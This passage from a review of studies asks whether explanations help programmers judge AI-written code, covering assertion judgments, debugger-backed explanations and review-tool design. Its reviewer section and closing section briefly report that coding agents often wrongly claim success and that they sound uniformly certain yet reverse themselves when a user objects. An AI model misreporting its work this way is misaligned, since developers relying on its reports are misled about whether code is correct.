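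The label made people more suspicious of AI-written code, but not better at judging it. Reviewers who accept or reject more patches of every kind don't have calibrated trust. Comments in the patches may also have affected participants' judgments. At the end, 82% said the comments had influenced them, though only 8% of their written reasons mentioned comments.

### When the explanation leaves out the error

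The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that varied both the correctness of the code and the quality of the explanation. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied assertions, lines that stop a program with an error if a condition is false. Here, the conditions stated what should be true of a function's result. Each of 86 Python programmers saw ten functions, each with an assertion that a language model had written, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly.

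Some assertions came without a comment. The others had one of four kinds:

- an exact comment, equivalent to the assertion
- an over-specified comment, which added a condition
- an under-specified comment, which left one out
- an incorrect comment, which did both.

Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions to be correct, but also 51% of the incorrect ones. If half of all assertions were wrong, an assertion they accepted would have about a 59% chance of being right (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.51)). Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better.

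Comments gave no significant overall benefit, and even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy. People who saw under-specified comments did worst. They were right 54% of the time, significantly less often than people who saw exact comments. People who saw no comment were right 63% of the time, but the paper treats their advantage over the under-specified group as anecdotal. The under-specified group was still more confident than the group without comments, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. The paper reports no similar loss of accuracy for incorrect comments.

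The running example shows how an incomplete comment can mislead. Suppose `dedupe` correctly keeps the order of its list, and a model proposes the assertion `assert ret == sorted(set(xs))`, where `ret` is the result. The comment reads, "The result contains each item of `xs` once." This is true of the function, but it omits the assertion's other requirement, that the items be in ascending order. For [3, 1, 2, 3], the function returns [3, 1, 2] and the assertion fails. A reader who checks the comment only against the function will see that they match and may not notice that the assertion is wrong.

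An exact comment would mention the ascending order, but it would only translate the assertion into English. The reader would still have to work out whether that requirement is right for the function. Participants had to make this judgment, which may be why accurate comments helped them so little.

One of the study's examples is a function that returns the distinct items two lists have in common. When shown a correct assertion about the function, 92% of participants recognised it as correct, but only 10% recognised an incorrect one as wrong. The incorrect assertion fails if a shared item appears twice in the first list, as with [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. Neither example in the function's documentation has such a repeat, so trying them would not have revealed the error.

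Ten more programmers thought aloud while they judged five of the functions, all with exact comments. When they decided an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an input on which it would fail, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Seven of the 12 judgements that involved intuition were wrong. In the main experiment, people also took longer to catch a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one (97 seconds).

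The functions were short, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original assertions and comments. Newer models would probably write fewer faulty ones, but that wouldn't make people better at noticing the rest. The researchers planned their tests of comments in advance, but decided to study the difference between correct and incorrect assertions only after seeing how large it was.

### Explanations with evidence attached

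None of those comments came with evidence that the assertion was right. Few experiments attach such evidence, but those that do suggest it may help. In the study of AutoSD by Kang and colleagues, explanations included the results of real debugger runs, and some of the proposed fixes were wrong. Two of the wrong fixes were for real bugs, and participants judged both more accurately with the explanation than without it, so the explanations didn't just make people accept more fixes. Across the study's 12 problems, accuracy rose on seven and fell on two. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 20 participants. Nobody saw the same explanations without the debugger results, so the study can't show how much those results helped.

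Kaufman and colleagues also cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which annotations containing formally verified assertions improved people's understanding of programs. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier work in which non-expert programmers used explanations to understand and fix AI-generated code, especially when the explanations showed what the code did as it ran. Execution results helped AI reviewers less in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), lowering the rate of wrongly rejected programs by only 1.5 percentage points.

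A better study of human participants would build on a design that Gao and colleagues propose. It would combine three levels of explanation with correct and flawed recommendations, so researchers could fill in both columns of the table of accepted patches. Adding a version with a test that participants can run would help separate the effect of evidence from the effect of more text.

### Clearer explanations and understanding

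Explanations might also help indirectly, by teaching people enough about code to find errors themselves. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 971 first-year engineering students who were learning C. For each of two short programs, students saw three explanations by GPT-4o. One group's explanations covered what the code did, the concept behind it and its goal. The other group's came from one general prompt, used three times.

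On open questions, such as how a recursive function compares with a loop, students with the diverse explanations scored about eight percentage points higher. For example, 47.9% answered correctly about a function that sums an array, compared with 40.2% of the other group. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.095). Multiple-choice scores were similar and mostly around 90%, which left little room for improvement. Every student saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none, and the students weren't asked to find faults.

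Readers may also like an explanation that doesn't help them. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) compared Python's standard error messages with versions rewritten by a language model. Programmers found the rewritten messages more readable and less demanding, but the paper warns that explanations that feel clearer may not improve repairs. Ratings of clarity are therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps people catch errors.

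### What reviewers ask for

Developers who review AI-written code describe much the same problem. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with 17 practitioners to design a tool for reviewing multi-file changes. In the first workshop, participants sorted the difficulties into four groups and voted on which were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes. Participants complained that agents present every part of a change with the same confidence, and can sound certain but then reverse themselves as soon as the user objects. With no sign of where the risks are, reviewers have to read everything equally carefully.

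The resulting design has three levels. The first is an overview that includes diagrams and a walk-through of the model's reasoning. The second rates the risk of each file and line, treating code that has rarely changed as riskier to alter, and shows an AI judge's verdict as traffic lights. The third divides the change into chunks, the smallest groups of edits that can go in together without breaking the program or its tests, and links each chunk to the relevant parts of the request and the model's reasoning.

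In a survey of 43 practitioners, the chunks received the highest average rating (3.91 out of 5) and the overview the lowest (3.50). Two-thirds of respondents thought the tool would help them assess whether a change was trustworthy. But they had only watched a video of a prototype, so the survey measured what appealed to them, not whether they would catch more errors. The researchers discarded another 54 responses that appeared to come from language models. They also acknowledge that the AI judge is itself a language model and can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent.

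### Claims that a reader can check

These studies give some support to explanations that make short claims about particular lines and include evidence a developer can rerun. For example, a note on `list(set(xs))` could read, "This line may change the order. `dedupe([1, 0])` returned `[0, 1]`." Supplying a counterexample may especially help people who don't yet suspect a problem, since the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study mostly looked for counterexamples only after becoming suspicious.

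This would also suit the way developers already check code. In the survey *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 73% of 116 respondents said they ran AI-generated code and checked the output, while 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running it. All but one had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Respondents who read code more carefully reported fewer such cases, although these habits were self-reported.

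Evidence can also persuade developers of a false claim, as the run on [1, 2, 3, 2] does with the claim about order. Agents often wrongly claim success, so a tool shouldn't rely on the agent to choose the example. It could use property-based testing to search for a counterexample and let the developer try other inputs.

Tying claims to lines of code doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Gao and colleagues' most detailed format did this and raised trust, but people followed correct recommendations no more often than with the written reasons alone. Longer explanations also take time to read. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, an exact comment added about 20 seconds to a judgement that took 94 seconds without one, and it didn't significantly improve accuracy. A short note should therefore separate the claims the system has tested from those it hasn't, instead of describing every line.

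Stated uncertainty could direct developers to the riskiest parts, but only if it reflects where the errors are. In tests by Ulfat and colleagues, most models were about as confident when they missed a conflict between code and comments as when they found one. The form of the warning also matters. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites a study in which highlighting tokens by their probability did not change programmers' behaviour. Probability measures how expected a token is, and a wrong token such as `set` may be highly expected. A warning such as "I have not tested whether this keeps the order" is more useful because it gives the developer something specific to try.

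Before it shows the explanation, a tool could also ask the developer what `dedupe([1, 0])` should return. In experiments with other decision aids, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with the task first, though this took them more effort.
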